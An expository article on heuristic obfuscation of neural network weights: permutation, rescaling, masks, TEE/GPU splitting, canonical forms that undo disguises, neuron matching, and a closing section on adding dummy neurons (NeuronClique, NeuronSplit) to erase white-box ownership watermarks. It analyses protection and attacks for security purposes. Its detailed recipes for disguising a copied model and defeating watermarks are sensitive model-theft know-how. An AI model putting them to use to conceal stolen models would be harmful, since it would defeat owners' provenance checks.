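# Disguising neural network weights and architecture by heuristic transformations

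## What is disguised, and from whom

Weight obfuscation means rewriting the weights of a trained neural network so that an observer cannot easily read or reuse the originals. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together with the network's layout they determine what the network computes. Because weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, companies that ship a model inside a phone app, or run it on hardware they do not control, have tried to disguise it. Someone who has copied a model can also rewrite its weights so that the original owner no longer recognises it.

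A network can be rewritten because many different settings of its weights, and even different arrangements of layers, compute the same function. A designer can pick one of these equivalents at random and expose it in place of the original. The methods are heuristic, meaning their designers check that some known attacks fail but do not prove that other attacks will fail.

### Neurons, layers and matrices

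A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, the activation. A common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. With one hidden layer between input and output, the whole network is

$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

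where $\sigma$ is the activation. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_1$ and entry $i$ of $b_1$ hold what comes into hidden neuron $i$, and column $i$ of $W_2$ holds what goes out of it. A step of the form $Wx + b$, without the activation, is a linear layer. Papers on GPU protection usually stack the inputs as rows of a matrix $X$ and write the layer as $XW$, so there a column of $W$, rather than a row, holds one neuron's incoming weights.

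Suppose a network has one input $x$, two ReLU neurons and one output. The first neuron computes ReLU$(2x+1)$, the second computes ReLU$(-x+3)$, and the output is 4 times the first plus 5 times the second. For $x = 1$ the neurons give 3 and 2, so the output is 22. Suppose we then swap the two neurons, multiply the incoming weight and bias of the original first neuron by 10, and reduce its outgoing weight from 4 to 0.4. The incoming weights and biases change from 2, 1, −1, 3 to −1, 3, 20, 10, but $x = 1$ still gives $5 \cdot 2 + 0.4 \cdot 30 = 22$, and the two networks agree on every other input as well.

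### Rewriting without changing the output

A change of this sort is a function-preserving transformation, meaning it alters the weights or layers but keeps the output for every input the same, apart from rounding. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) write the condition for a change $g$ to the weights as $f(g \cdot \theta, x) = f(\theta, x)$ for all weight settings $\theta$ and all inputs $x$. Because the condition covers all inputs, a compressed network does not qualify just by agreeing with the original on a test set.

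Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, rescaled the weights of six image classifiers and inserted layers to compensate. This changed each classifier's accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points.

The main kinds of rewriting are these:

- Permutation reorders the neurons of a hidden layer along with their connections. Swapping neurons 1 and 2 swaps two rows of $W_1$, two entries of $b_1$ and two columns of $W_2$.
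- Scaling multiplies a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, as with the 10 above.
- Dummy neurons add nothing to the output. One example is a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero; another is a pair of identical neurons with outgoing weights $v$ and $-v$, which cancel.
- Layer splitting replaces one linear layer by two. Any invertible matrix $g$ will do: apply $g$ first and $Wg^{-1}$ second, and the product is $W$ again.
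- Architecture padding adds layers, channels or operations so that the structure looks different from outside. Song and colleagues, for instance, insert extra nodes whose outputs no real layer uses.
- A mask is a secret matrix $M$ added to the weights, so that the observer sees $W + M$.

Which of these transformations a designer can use depends on the network. Permutation works with any activation. Scaling requires one whose output is multiplied by the same positive factor as its input, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that sigmoid and tanh lack this property. With tanh, a designer can still flip the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. The attention layers of language models allow further changes. In a standard attention layer, the query and key matrices affect the result only through their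 product, so a designer can multiply one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse. Zhao and colleagues list this among the symmetries of the architecture.

The random choices that fix a particular disguise (which order, which factors, which mask) are its key. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ possible orderings, about $10^{1884}$ for $n = 768$, as well as $n$ free scaling factors. However many keys there are, an attacker doesn't need to guess the right one if something useful stays the same under all of them. In the small network above, for example, the ratio of the first neuron's incoming weight to its bias was 2 to 1 before the rewriting and is still 2 to 1 after it.

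Unlike the other disguises on the list, a mask makes the network compute the wrong thing. When $W + M$ replaces $W$, somebody who knows $M$ has to correct the result. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, accordingly treat a disguise as a pair of operations, one that hides the weights and one that recovers the correct product $XW$ from the product with the hidden weights. For a mask, recovery means subtracting $XM$. If every entry of $M$ were random, the mask would hide $W$ very well, but computing $XM$ would take as much work as computing $XW$. Practical masks are therefore sparse (most entries are zero) or low-rank (the columns span only a few directions), which reduces the work of computing $XM$ but also gives an attacker structure to exploit.

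### Who is looking

In the simplest situation, the observer holds the whole disguised model. A phone app that works offline has to include its model. According to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, the model file contains the structure, trained weights, operators, input and output formats, and often a vocabulary or a set of labels. Extracting it can be as simple as unpacking the app and searching for the file extensions that common frameworks use. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) describes a tool meant to prevent this, which renames operators, hides the parameters, and adds extra layers and shortcuts. The observer can also be the original owner of a copied model, who has the whole disguised file because another developer published it under a new name, and who tries to see through the disguise.

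In other cases, the observer has no model file and sees only the traces that a running model leaves in hardware, such as memory traffic or timing. Huang and colleagues describe one attack that trains a predictor on the power consumption of openly available models and then infers a victim model's architecture from its power trace, and another that infers operator types and layer settings from the processor's cache. Reordering neurons does not stop these attacks, because a permuted matrix has the same size as the original and multiplying by it takes the same steps. The owner has to change the visible sequence of operations, which architecture padding does.

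The remaining situation divides the model between two pieces of hardware in the same device. One is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the device's owner is not supposed to be able to read. TEEs are too slow and small to run the whole model practically. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports a slowdown of up to 50 times, and *NNSplitter* (2023) gives about 10 megabytes as the secure memory available to trusted applications. The TEE therefore keeps the key, while an ordinary GPU does the heavy multiplications and receives only disguised weights. The attacker is the device's owner, who can record everything that reaches the GPU. Zhou and colleagues also assume that this attacker can identify the public base model, the openly available network from which the private one was fine-tuned. That assumption is realistic,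 and because fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, the base model gives the attacker a fair idea of the hidden matrix.

### A complete copy is a usable copy

A disguise cannot stop an observer who holds the whole disguised model from using it. The file has to run on the recipient's device and produce correct answers, so whoever has the file has a working model. This follows from the definition of a function-preserving transformation, so it holds for any choice of permutation or scaling. Song and colleagues criticize earlier schemes for mobile apps on the same grounds, because recipients of a delivered model get valid outputs whether or not they have any right to them. In their tests, models protected by ModelObfuscator and by a later scheme, DynaMO, worked normally without credentials.

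Cryptographers faced this problem earlier, in software that has to hide a decryption key inside its own code. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (Speith, Schweins and colleagues, 2021), a study of chip-design tools, distinguishes two attacks on such software. In key extraction, the attacker recovers the key. In code lifting, the attacker copies the decryption routine out of the program and runs it without learning the key, so a scheme that resists only key extraction may offer no security. In a disguised network, the original weights correspond to the key, and an attacker lifts the code by copying the network's file.

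A disguise can still hide where the model came from, how it is built, and what its weights are in readable form. Hiding these has some value to an owner, because an attacker who can inspect a model's internals can more easily craft inputs that fool it. Preventing such attacks was a main purpose of ModelObfuscator. This protection is limited, since the hidden pieces must combine into the original function whenever the model runs, and Huang and colleagues argue that the intermediate states this exposes can be enough to recover them. Disguise seems to suit a copier better than an owner, because the copier already has the working model and only needs to hide its origin to avoid being caught with it.

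An owner who wants to prevent unauthorised use has to keep something out of the file. Song and colleagues do this in software by splitting each correction factor in two, building one part into the model and issuing the other, encrypted, to authorised users. The file alone is therefore not a complete model. The protection lasts as long as nobody with a key passes it on, and their threat model assumes that authorised users won't. A TEE that holds the key does the same in hardware, but the user never sees the missing part.

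Ordinary encryption differs from disguise because it protects a model only until the device decrypts it to run it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a large study of mobile apps, reports that every encrypted model it examined could be extracted by fairly simple observation of the running app. Cryptographic program obfuscation hides a program's workings while keeping it runnable. Unlike the heuristic schemes, it has an exact definition of what the code may reveal and a proof from stated assumptions.

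### What counts as breaking a disguise

An attacker's most demanding goal is to recover the exact weights, up to reordering and rescaling, since a copy that differs only in these ways works as well as the original. Most thieves would settle for a surrogate model, a reconstruction that performs about as well as the private one. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the surrogate's accuracy is within five percentage points of the private model's. Some attackers may want only the architecture, perhaps to look for a similar public model to use instead. An owner who suspects copying wants proof of origin, and a watermark or a telling similarity between weights may be enough, without any reconstruction.

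A disguise can serve one of these goals well and another badly, so calling a model "protected" means little without naming the goal. Permuting a layer ruins a position-by-position comparison of two weight files, so it may defeat a careless test of origin. But it leaves every weight value exposed, and *TEESlice* (2024) warns that such schemes may be cracked for this reason.

The natural standard for surrogates is the black-box baseline, which is what an attacker can achieve by querying the model without seeing any weights. Zhang and colleagues define it as the case where the entire model is inside a TEE that returns only predicted labels, and they treat this as the best protection possible for a scheme that shares work with a GPU. In their experiments, an attacker with full access to the weights reached 4.24 times the accuracy of a black-box attacker. A good disguise should reduce the attacker's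 success to the baseline, but cannot reduce it further because the model's answers always reveal some information.

Zhou and colleagues measured the same gap on four newer models, three for language and one for images. Their black-box attacker fine-tuned the public base model on at most 1% of the task data and averaged 62.5% accuracy, against 91.1% for an attacker who had the private weights. They also tried fine-tuning from the disguised weights without the key, under six disguises. This gave about 40% accuracy, so the disguised weights were a worse starting point than the public model. The 40% result shows that one naive attack fails, but it isn't evidence of security because it doesn't measure what an attacker could do after undoing part of the disguise.

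The advantage of seeing the weights was a factor of 4.24 in one study and 1.46 in the other, so these ratios do not carry over between settings. The black-box baseline also depends on the public model the attacker starts from. On the same language-inference task, Zhou and colleagues' black-box attacker got 45.8% starting from the older BERT-Base and 72.4% starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B. On a two-way sentiment task, it got 51.2% starting from the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is barely better than chance, although 1% of that dataset is about 670 labelled sentences. A more skilful black-box attacker could probably do better, which would mean that less of the gap is due to the exposed weights.

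Both studies also limit the attacker's queries to less than about 1% of the training data. If a TEE takes part in every answer, it could in principle count the queries and enforce such a limit. But someone who holds the complete disguised file can run it on every input they have and train a surrogate on the answers.

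## A permuted and rescaled network and its standard form

Someone who has the complete disguised file can undo a permutation or rescaling without running the model. A short calculation on the weights converts the original network and every permuted or rescaled copy to the same standard version, called the canonical form. The calculation uses properties that neither change affects, such as the 2-to-1 ratio between a weight and a bias in the earlier example.

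### Both symmetries in matrix form

Let $h_0 = x$ be the input of a network with $L$ weight matrices, and let $h_l = \sigma(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$ be the output of hidden layer $l$, where $\sigma$ is ReLU. The network's output is $W_L h_{L-1} + b_L$. A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, so $PW_l$ contains the rows of $W_l$ in a new order. A diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries $d_1, d_2, \dots$ rescales the neurons, since $DW_l$ multiplies row $i$ by $d_i$. To disguise layer $l$, make three replacements:

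$$W_l \to PDW_l, \qquad b_l \to PDb_l, \qquad W_{l+1} \to W_{l+1}D^{-1}P^{-1}.$$

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, write the two symmetries in this way, one at a time. The output stays the same because ReLU treats each entry of a vector separately, which gives $\sigma(Pz) = P\sigma(z)$, and because $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$ for any positive $c$, which gives $\sigma(Dz) = D\sigma(z)$. The next layer therefore receives

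$$W_{l+1}D^{-1}P^{-1}\,\sigma\big(PD(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)\big) = W_{l+1}D^{-1}P^{-1}PD\,\sigma(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l) = W_{l+1}h_l,$$

exactly as before. A negative factor would break the argument, since ReLU$(-z)$ is not $-$ReLU$(z)$.

A designer can disguise all hidden layers at once, each with its own $P_l$ and $D_l$. Every matrix between two hidden layers then changes on both sides:

$$W'_l = P_l D_l W_l D_{l-1}^{-1} P_{l-1}^{-1}, \qquad b'_l = P_l D_l b_l.$$

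The matrices for the input and the output are identities because pixels and class labels have a fixed order and scale. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) define equivalent weights by this formula in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU network*.

Rescaling hides less than you would expect from the number of free factors, because it preserves the product of the weights along any path from an input to an output through one neuron per layer. Each hidden neuron's factor multiplies one incoming weight on the path and divides one outgoing weight, so it cancels. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) proves that these products, similar products that start from a bias, and the signs of the weights together determine a network up to scaling, provided that no hidden neuron has all its incoming or all its outgoing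 weights equal to zero. Comparing path products is a poor practical test, though, because there are so many of them. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs has 89,400 weights but 78.4 million full paths.

### Computing the canonical form

It is cheaper to choose one standard scale and one standard order. Start with the first hidden layer and do the following for each layer in turn:

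1. For each neuron $i$, compute the length $r_i$ of its incoming weight vector, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Leave the bias out.
2. Divide the neuron's incoming weights and bias by $r_i$.
3. Multiply its outgoing weights, which are column $i$ of the next matrix, by $r_i$.
4. Sort the neurons by a fixed rule, for example by largest first incoming weight, then by the second weight if the first ones are equal, and so on, with the bias last.
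5. Put the columns of the next matrix in the same order, then go on to that layer.

The layers must be processed in this order because steps 3 and 5 change the numbers that determine the next layer's lengths and sorting. The factors from the last hidden layer go into the output weights and stay there.

A disguised copy has the same standard form as the original, as long as no two neurons in a layer are identical. Suppose the disguise multiplied a neuron's incoming weights by $d_i$ and divided its outgoing weights by $d_i$. Its incoming vector now has length $d_i r_i$, so dividing by the length removes $d_i$. Multiplying the outgoing weights by $d_i r_i$ then leaves them at $r_i$ times their original values, the same as for the original neuron. The two first layers now contain the same neurons in different orders, and sorting makes the orders agree. The second layer then receives its inputs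 in the same order and at the same scale in both networks, so the same argument applies to each later layer in turn.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues begin their main proof with this rescaling to unit length. Erdogan's 2025 master's thesis on generating network weights, *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, uses it as half of a canonical representation, following a 2022 procedure by Pittorino and colleagues. For classifiers, Erdogan also rescales the whole output layer to a fixed size. This keeps the predicted label but changes the output scores, so it does not preserve the function in the sense used here.

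The procedure needs only one pass through the weights and one sort per layer. Sorting 768 neurons takes several thousand comparisons, so the huge number of possible keys gives no protection.

### A worked example

Take the network

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + 4x_2 + 5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1 + 12x_2 + 13).$$

To disguise it, multiply what comes into the first neuron by 2 and what comes into the second by 3, divide their outgoing weights to match, and swap them. The incoming vectors of the disguised network have lengths $\sqrt{15^2 + 36^2} = 39$ and $\sqrt{6^2 + 8^2} = 10$, while those of the original have lengths 5 and 13. Dividing by these lengths and sorting by the first weight gives the same two neurons in both cases:

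| Version | Incoming weights | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, neuron 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 2 |
| Original, neuron 2 | (5, 12) | 13 | −1 |
| Disguised, neuron 1 | (15, 36) | 39 | −1/3 |
| Disguised, neuron 2 | (6, 8) | 10 | 1 |
| Canonical form, neuron 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 10 |
| Canonical form, neuron 2 | (5/13, 12/13) | 1 | −13 |

For the input (1, 1), the original gives $2 \cdot 12 - 30 = -6$, the disguised version gives $-\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 90 + 24 = -6$, and the canonical form gives $10 \cdot 2.4 - 13 \cdot \tfrac{30}{13} = -6$.

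### Can a disguiser do anything else?

Equivalent weights always give the same function. The converse would be that two networks of the same shape that compute the same function always have the same canonical form. If it holds, a disguiser who keeps the layer sizes can only permute and rescale the weights, and the procedure above undoes both changes.

Stock and Gribonval show that, for a network with one hidden layer, the network's values on some bounded region of inputs determine its weights, up to permutation and scaling, if and only if the network satisfies two conditions.

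First, it must have no twins, which are two neurons in the same layer whose incoming weights and biases are multiples of each other. If the multiple is positive, their outputs are proportional, and a designer can move outgoing weight from one to the other without changing the sum. If the multiple is negative, it can also be possible to change the parameters without changing the output. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - x) + t$ equals $x$ for every value of $t$.

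Second, the network must be irreducible, which rules out a trick with signs. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, a designer can flip the sign of everything that comes into a neuron if some other part of the network absorbs the leftover $z$. In a group of neurons, the leftovers may cancel except for a constant, which fits into the output bias. This happens in

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x) - 1.$$

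The two sides have the same shape and are equal for every input, yet neither is a permuted and rescaled version of the other. One can check for this by multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and adding up the results within every possible group of neurons, including groups of one. The network is irreducible if none of these sums is zero.

The worked example passes both tests. The vector (3, 4, 5) is not a multiple of (5, 12, 13), and the sums are (6, 8) for the first neuron, (−5, −12) for the second and (1, −4) for both together. Failing either test requires exact equalities between weights, so randomly drawn weights pass with probability one. Stock and Gribonval also compare one-hidden-layer networks of different widths. Their result implies that adding neurons to a network that passes both tests, without changing its output, must create either a twin or a neuron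 whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. This helps anyone trying to find and remove dummy neurons.

### Deeper networks

With more than one hidden layer the question is harder, and the known proofs rely on the geometry of the function. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each. The regions meet along creases, where some neuron switches on or off. In the worked example the creases are the lines $3x_1 + 4x_2 + 5 = 0$ and $5x_1 + 12x_2 + 13 = 0$. Crossing the first line changes the slope of the output by (6, 8), which is 10 times the neuron's normalised weights, (0.6, 0.8). So the position of a crease determines a neuron's normalised weights and bias, apart from their sign, and the change in slope determines its outgoing weight. Creases from deeper layers bend where they cross creases from earlier ones, and how much they bend depends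 on the weight between the two neurons.

In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) use this geometry in an attack that needs only queries. Their algorithm searches along random lines for points where the slope changes and fits a flat surface through each one. It then checks whether the surface continues far away without bending, which would mean that it belongs to the first layer. To find deeper layers, the algorithm follows creases to their intersections. In tests on small networks, it recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers very accurately, and the second layer of networks with two. The number of queries for the first layer grew in proportion to its number of neurons. Adding noise to the outputs defeats the method. The method is also inefficient for convolutional networks, because it treats every position in the image as having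 separate neurons.

Permuting and rescaling the weights gives no protection to a network on which this attack works, because the attacker can already recover the canonical form from the network's outputs. Rolnick and Körding prove that the attack works for fully connected ReLU networks if the creases of every two connected neurons intersect. They also assume that neighbouring regions never share the same linear function, and they exclude a set of networks that has probability zero when weights are drawn randomly.

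Bona-Pellissier and colleagues ask for less contact between creases but restrict the shape of the network. They consider two networks with the same layer sizes that agree on some region of inputs, and prove that the weights must be equivalent if both networks meet these conditions:

- In each hidden layer, no neuron's incoming weights are a combination of the other neurons' weights. This rules out any hidden layer wider than the layer before it.
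- Every hidden neuron switches on or off somewhere inside the region.
- The switch affects the output, because the later layers do not cancel or block it there.
- The creases of later layers never join up into a complete flat surface, which could pass for a crease of an earlier layer.

Rolnick and Körding's theorem covers networks whose layers get wider, but it requires intersections that the other paper considers a strong assumption. Both sets of conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that doesn't meet them may still have no other equivalents.

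Phuong and Lampert answer a different question, namely which rewriting rules preserve the function of every network of a given shape. They consider single-output networks whose other layers have at least two neurons each and never widen from input to output. For each such shape, they construct a network whose function determines its weights up to permutation and scaling, at least among networks without certain rare coincidences between weights. No third rule works for this network, so none works for every network of that shape. This is why they call permutation and scaling the only function-preserving transformations. Their theorem does not imply that every network's function determines its weights this way.

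Some networks do have further equivalents, and these are not rare coincidences. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give an example with two hidden layers of one neuron each:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x + a) - 1 - a\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

The first neuron switches on at $x = -a$, but the second stays off until $x = 1$, so the first switch does not affect the output. With $a = 1$ the biases are 1 and −2, and with $a = 5$ they are 5 and −6. All the incoming weights are already 1, so the canonical form leaves both versions unchanged, and they still look different even though they compute the same function. The same freedom exists whenever the two incoming weights are positive and the second bias is negative. Because these conditions are inequalities, small changes to the weights do not remove it.

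Sets of this kind have positive measure, so randomly drawn weights can land in them. Rolnick and Körding describe a similar case in larger networks, where a neuron in one layer is always off when a given neuron in the previous layer is on. A small change to the weight between them then doesn't affect the output. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, show more generally that the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function varies across the weight space.

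A disguiser could use this freedom to disguise a copy in a way that canonicalization does not fully undo, though the effect may be small in practice. In Rolnick and Körding's tests, the algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the second layer's weights, partly because of ambiguities like these, but still found the rest. Those networks were very small, so the result is only weak evidence about large ones.

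A disguiser who cares only about realistic inputs can make more kinds of changes. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues note that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + a) - a$ equals $x$ for every $x \geq 1$ and every positive $a$. If no real input falls below 1, users will never notice a change from one positive $a$ to another. Such a change does not strictly preserve the function, but someone copying the network may not mind.

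### Where sorting breaks down

Canonicalization by sorting works on an exact copy with no special structure. Real files cause several problems.

Two neurons with the same first weight can be ordered by their second weight. Positive twins can't be ordered this way, because their incoming weights and biases are identical after normalisation. Their outgoing weights may differ, but those depend on the order and scale of the next layer, which the procedure has not fixed yet. The simplest solution is to merge the twins into one neuron and add their outgoing weights, which also removes the freedom to move weight between them.

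Dead neurons need separate treatment too. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, a disguiser can give it any incoming weights and so place it anywhere in the sorted list. If its incoming weights are all zero, $r_i = 0$ and step 2 divides by zero. Such a neuron outputs a constant, which can go into the next layer's biases.

Rounding affects ordinary neurons as well. Suppose a layer has 768 neurons with 768 inputs each, and the weights are spread like random numbers. After normalisation, a typical weight is about 0.036 in size. Near that value, neighbours in the sorted list have first weights about 0.0002 apart, while bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, stores values in steps of about 0.00024. Many neighbours will therefore tie or change places when somebody rescales the weights and saves them again. This happens far less often with 32-bit numbers, but even a single swap makes step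 5 put two columns of the next matrix in the wrong order. If one of them is the first column, the next layer sorts by the wrong weights and its order can change completely.

Fine-tuning after copying does the same thing on a larger scale, because it changes many weights at once. A copier can do this deliberately. The two files may then look unrelated in a sorted comparison, even though no neuron has changed much.

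### Matching against a reference model

If a related model is available, an investigator can skip the sorting and match each neuron to its counterpart in that model. Suppose a reference network has two neurons with normalised weights (0.60, 0.80) and (0.59, −0.81), and fine-tuning changes them to (0.59, 0.81) and (0.60, −0.80). Sorting by the first weight now puts them in the opposite order. Matching by distance still pairs them correctly, because each neuron is about 0.014 from its own earlier version and at least 1.6 from the other's.

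In a large layer, matching each neuron to its nearest counterpart can assign the same reference neuron twice. The investigator therefore builds a table of distances, with one row for each neuron of the disguised network and one column for each neuron of the reference, and chooses exactly one cell from every row and column to minimize the total distance. This is the linear assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

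A table with two neurons shows how the algorithm works. Suppose the rows are (1, 2) for neuron A and (2, 9) for neuron B, giving their distances to two reference neurons. Both are closest to the first reference neuron, but matching A to it leaves B with the second, for a total distance of 10. The algorithm subtracts the smallest entry of each row from that row, which leaves (0, 1) and (0, 7), and then does the same for each column, which leaves (0, 0) and (0, 6). Subtracting a number from a whole row or column lowers the total of every complete assignment by the same amount, so the best assignment stays the same. The algorithm can now use the zeros to match A to the second reference neuron and B to the first, for a total of 4 in the original distances. When the zeros do not allow a complete assignment, the algorithm makes further adjustments of the same kind until they do.

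Matching tolerates much more change than sorting. Two unrelated random vectors of length 1 with 768 entries are usually about 1.4 apart, since they are nearly at right angles. If fine-tuning moves a neuron's normalised weights by a distance of 0.1, which would ruin a sorted order, the neuron's true counterpart is still by far the closest. Real neurons can resemble each other more than random vectors do, so the margin will often be smaller.

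Erdogan describes two ways to compare neurons, both from earlier work by Ainsworth and colleagues. One compares their weights. The other feeds the same data to both networks and compares the neurons' outputs, which takes longer but gives better matches. In a deep network, comparing weights in the second layer requires the right order in the first. Erdogan warns that the available methods for aligning whole networks remove scaling exactly but permutation only approximately. He is mainly concerned with networks trained separately, which may have no true neuron-by-neuron correspondence. For a lightly fine-tuned copy, matching neurons layer by layer, starting with the first, should be much more reliable, because the inputs have a known order.

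The algorithm always returns an assignment, even for two unrelated models. Before drawing any conclusion about copying, an investigator has to check how small the distances are compared with those between models known to be unrelated.

### What the attacker recovers

Without a related model, the attacker can recover only the network's canonical form. In the worked example, that form has an outgoing weight of 10, which could have come from 2 times 5 or from 1 times 10. The attacker also can't recover the original order of the neurons after a random permutation, because training usually starts from random weights and so gives the order no particular meaning.

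For most purposes, a thief doesn't need the owner's original order and scaling, because the standard form computes the same function and is as easy to fine-tune or inspect as the original. They matter only when something else depends on them, such as an update that the owner distributes as a list of changes to individual weights. In that case, the thief can recover them using a related model. Matching weight vectors between the two models gives the order, and comparing the lengths of matched vectors gives the scaling factors. For example, (15, 36) is 3 times as long as (5, 12), so the factor is 3. ArrowMatch, an attack on models that run partly on an untrusted GPU, uses the public base model as its reference.

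### NeuPerm and the cost of permutation

In exact arithmetic, permutation does not affect accuracy. On a real computer, adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a sum, but Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *NeuPerm*, provide some evidence that this matters little. They use permutation to disrupt malware that attackers hide in the weights of shared models. The program that extracts the malware reads each piece from a particular position in the file, so reordering the neurons scrambles the malware while the model keeps working.

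Gilkarov and Dubin's tool reorders neurons in ordinary layers, channels in convolutional layers and attention heads in language models. Shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, limit what it can reorder, because both sides of the addition must keep the same order. The tool therefore permutes only the layers inside each block. Even so, it moves 76% of the parameters in the image classifier DenseNet121, 80% in ResNet50, 88% in ResNet101 and all of them in VGG11, which has no shortcuts. In the language model Llama-3.2-1B it moves about 60%. They report that scores fell by on the order of 0.01%.

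Permutation therefore has practically no downside for anyone who wants to disguise a model, whether owner or copier. Its protection against malware is less certain. Gilkarov and Dubin calculate that if each hidden bit has at most a 99% chance of staying in place, a payload of 1,000 bits survives with a probability of at most about 0.00004. This assumes that the bits move independently, but all the bits in one neuron's row move together. It also assumes that the extraction program reads fixed positions. An attacker who expected NeuPerm could have the program sort the neurons before reading them, and arrange the malware to match the sorted order.

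## Dummy neurons added to erase a watermark

Unlike reordering and rescaling, adding neurons changes the shape of a network's weight matrices, which can break the software an owner uses to recognise a copied model.

### Reading an owner's message from the weights

A watermark is a message that an owner hides in a model to identify copies later. A black-box watermark appears in the model's answers to special inputs, so the owner only has to query a suspect model. A white-box watermark is stored in chosen weights or in the activations (outputs) of chosen neurons, so the owner needs the suspect model's file to read it. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes how an owner could use both in a dispute, first collecting evidence through queries and then obtaining the file with the help of law enforcement.

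In one of the earliest white-box schemes, by Uchida and colleagues, the owner picks a convolutional layer, a secret string of bits and a secret random matrix $A$. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes the layer's weights towards values that encode the string. To read the string, the owner averages the weights across one dimension of the layer, writes the averages as a vector $\hat w$ and computes $A\hat w$. Each positive entry of $A\hat w$ is read as a 1 and every other entry as a 0.

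Suppose $\hat w = (0.3, -0.2, 0.5)$ and one row of $A$ is $(1, 2, -1)$. Their product is $0.3 - 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.6$, so the bit is 0. If a copier reorders the neurons and $\hat w$ becomes $(0.5, 0.3, -0.2)$, the product is 1.3 and the bit flips to 1. If the copier adds a neuron, $\hat w$ becomes longer than the rows of $A$, so the product can't be computed.

An unrelated model gets about half the bits right by chance, so a verifier needs an error rate clearly below 50%. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, the highest acceptable error rate was between 34.5% and 46.3%, depending on the scheme. They tested nine schemes of three types:

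- Five schemes use the weights. Besides Uchida's, these are RIGA, which replaces the matrix $A$ by a small trained network; IPR-GAN, which uses the signs of scaling factors in an image generator; Greedy Residuals, which uses only the largest weights; and Lottery, which hides a QR code in the pattern of weights that the owner has removed from the network.
- DeepSigns and IPR-IC use activations, the second in a network that writes image captions.
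- DeepIPR and Passport-Aware Normalization use "passports", secret inputs that the owner combines with the weights to obtain the signature.

### Neurons that cancel

Yan and colleagues' simplest construction, NeuronZero, adds dummy neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. A verifier can easily find and delete these neurons, so they designed two less obvious constructions.

NeuronClique adds several neurons with the same incoming weights and chooses outgoing weights that sum to zero. For example, if two copies of a neuron have outgoing weights +7 and −7 and both output 12, the next layer receives $84 - 84 = 0$. For a larger group, the attacker draws all but one set of outgoing weights at random to imitate the distribution of the real weights, and chooses the last set to cancel the others.

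NeuronSplit replaces a real neuron with several copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's. The neuron ReLU$(3x_1 + 4x_2 + 5)$ from the earlier example has outgoing weight 2. For the input (1, 1) it outputs 12 and contributes 24. Two copies with outgoing weights 0.5 and 1.5 contribute $6 + 18 = 24$. Unlike the pair with +7 and −7, these copies each supply part of the original neuron's contribution, so deleting either damages the network.

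### Injection and camouflage

The attacker adds neurons to every layer because the watermark could be anywhere, and hides the copies by working from the last hidden layer back to the first. Suppose two copies in the second layer both have an incoming weight of 2 from the same first-layer neuron. The attacker then splits that neuron in two and can divide the weight differently for each second-layer copy, for instance into 0.5 and 1.5 for one and 3 and −1 for the other. Both copies still receive the same total, but their incoming weights no longer match.

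Next, the attacker rescales the copies and shuffles them among the real neurons. Multiplying the second split copy's incoming weights and bias by 3, and dividing its outgoing weight by 3, gives it incoming weights (9, 12), bias 15 and outgoing weight 0.5. Its incoming weights no longer match the first copy's, and the two outgoing weights no longer add up to 2.

In convolutional layers, the attacker can also enlarge the filters, for example from 3×3 to 5×5. The simplest way is to fill the new border with zeros. To make the border less obvious, the attacker splits a neuron into two copies and gives the borders of their outgoing filters opposite values, which cancel.

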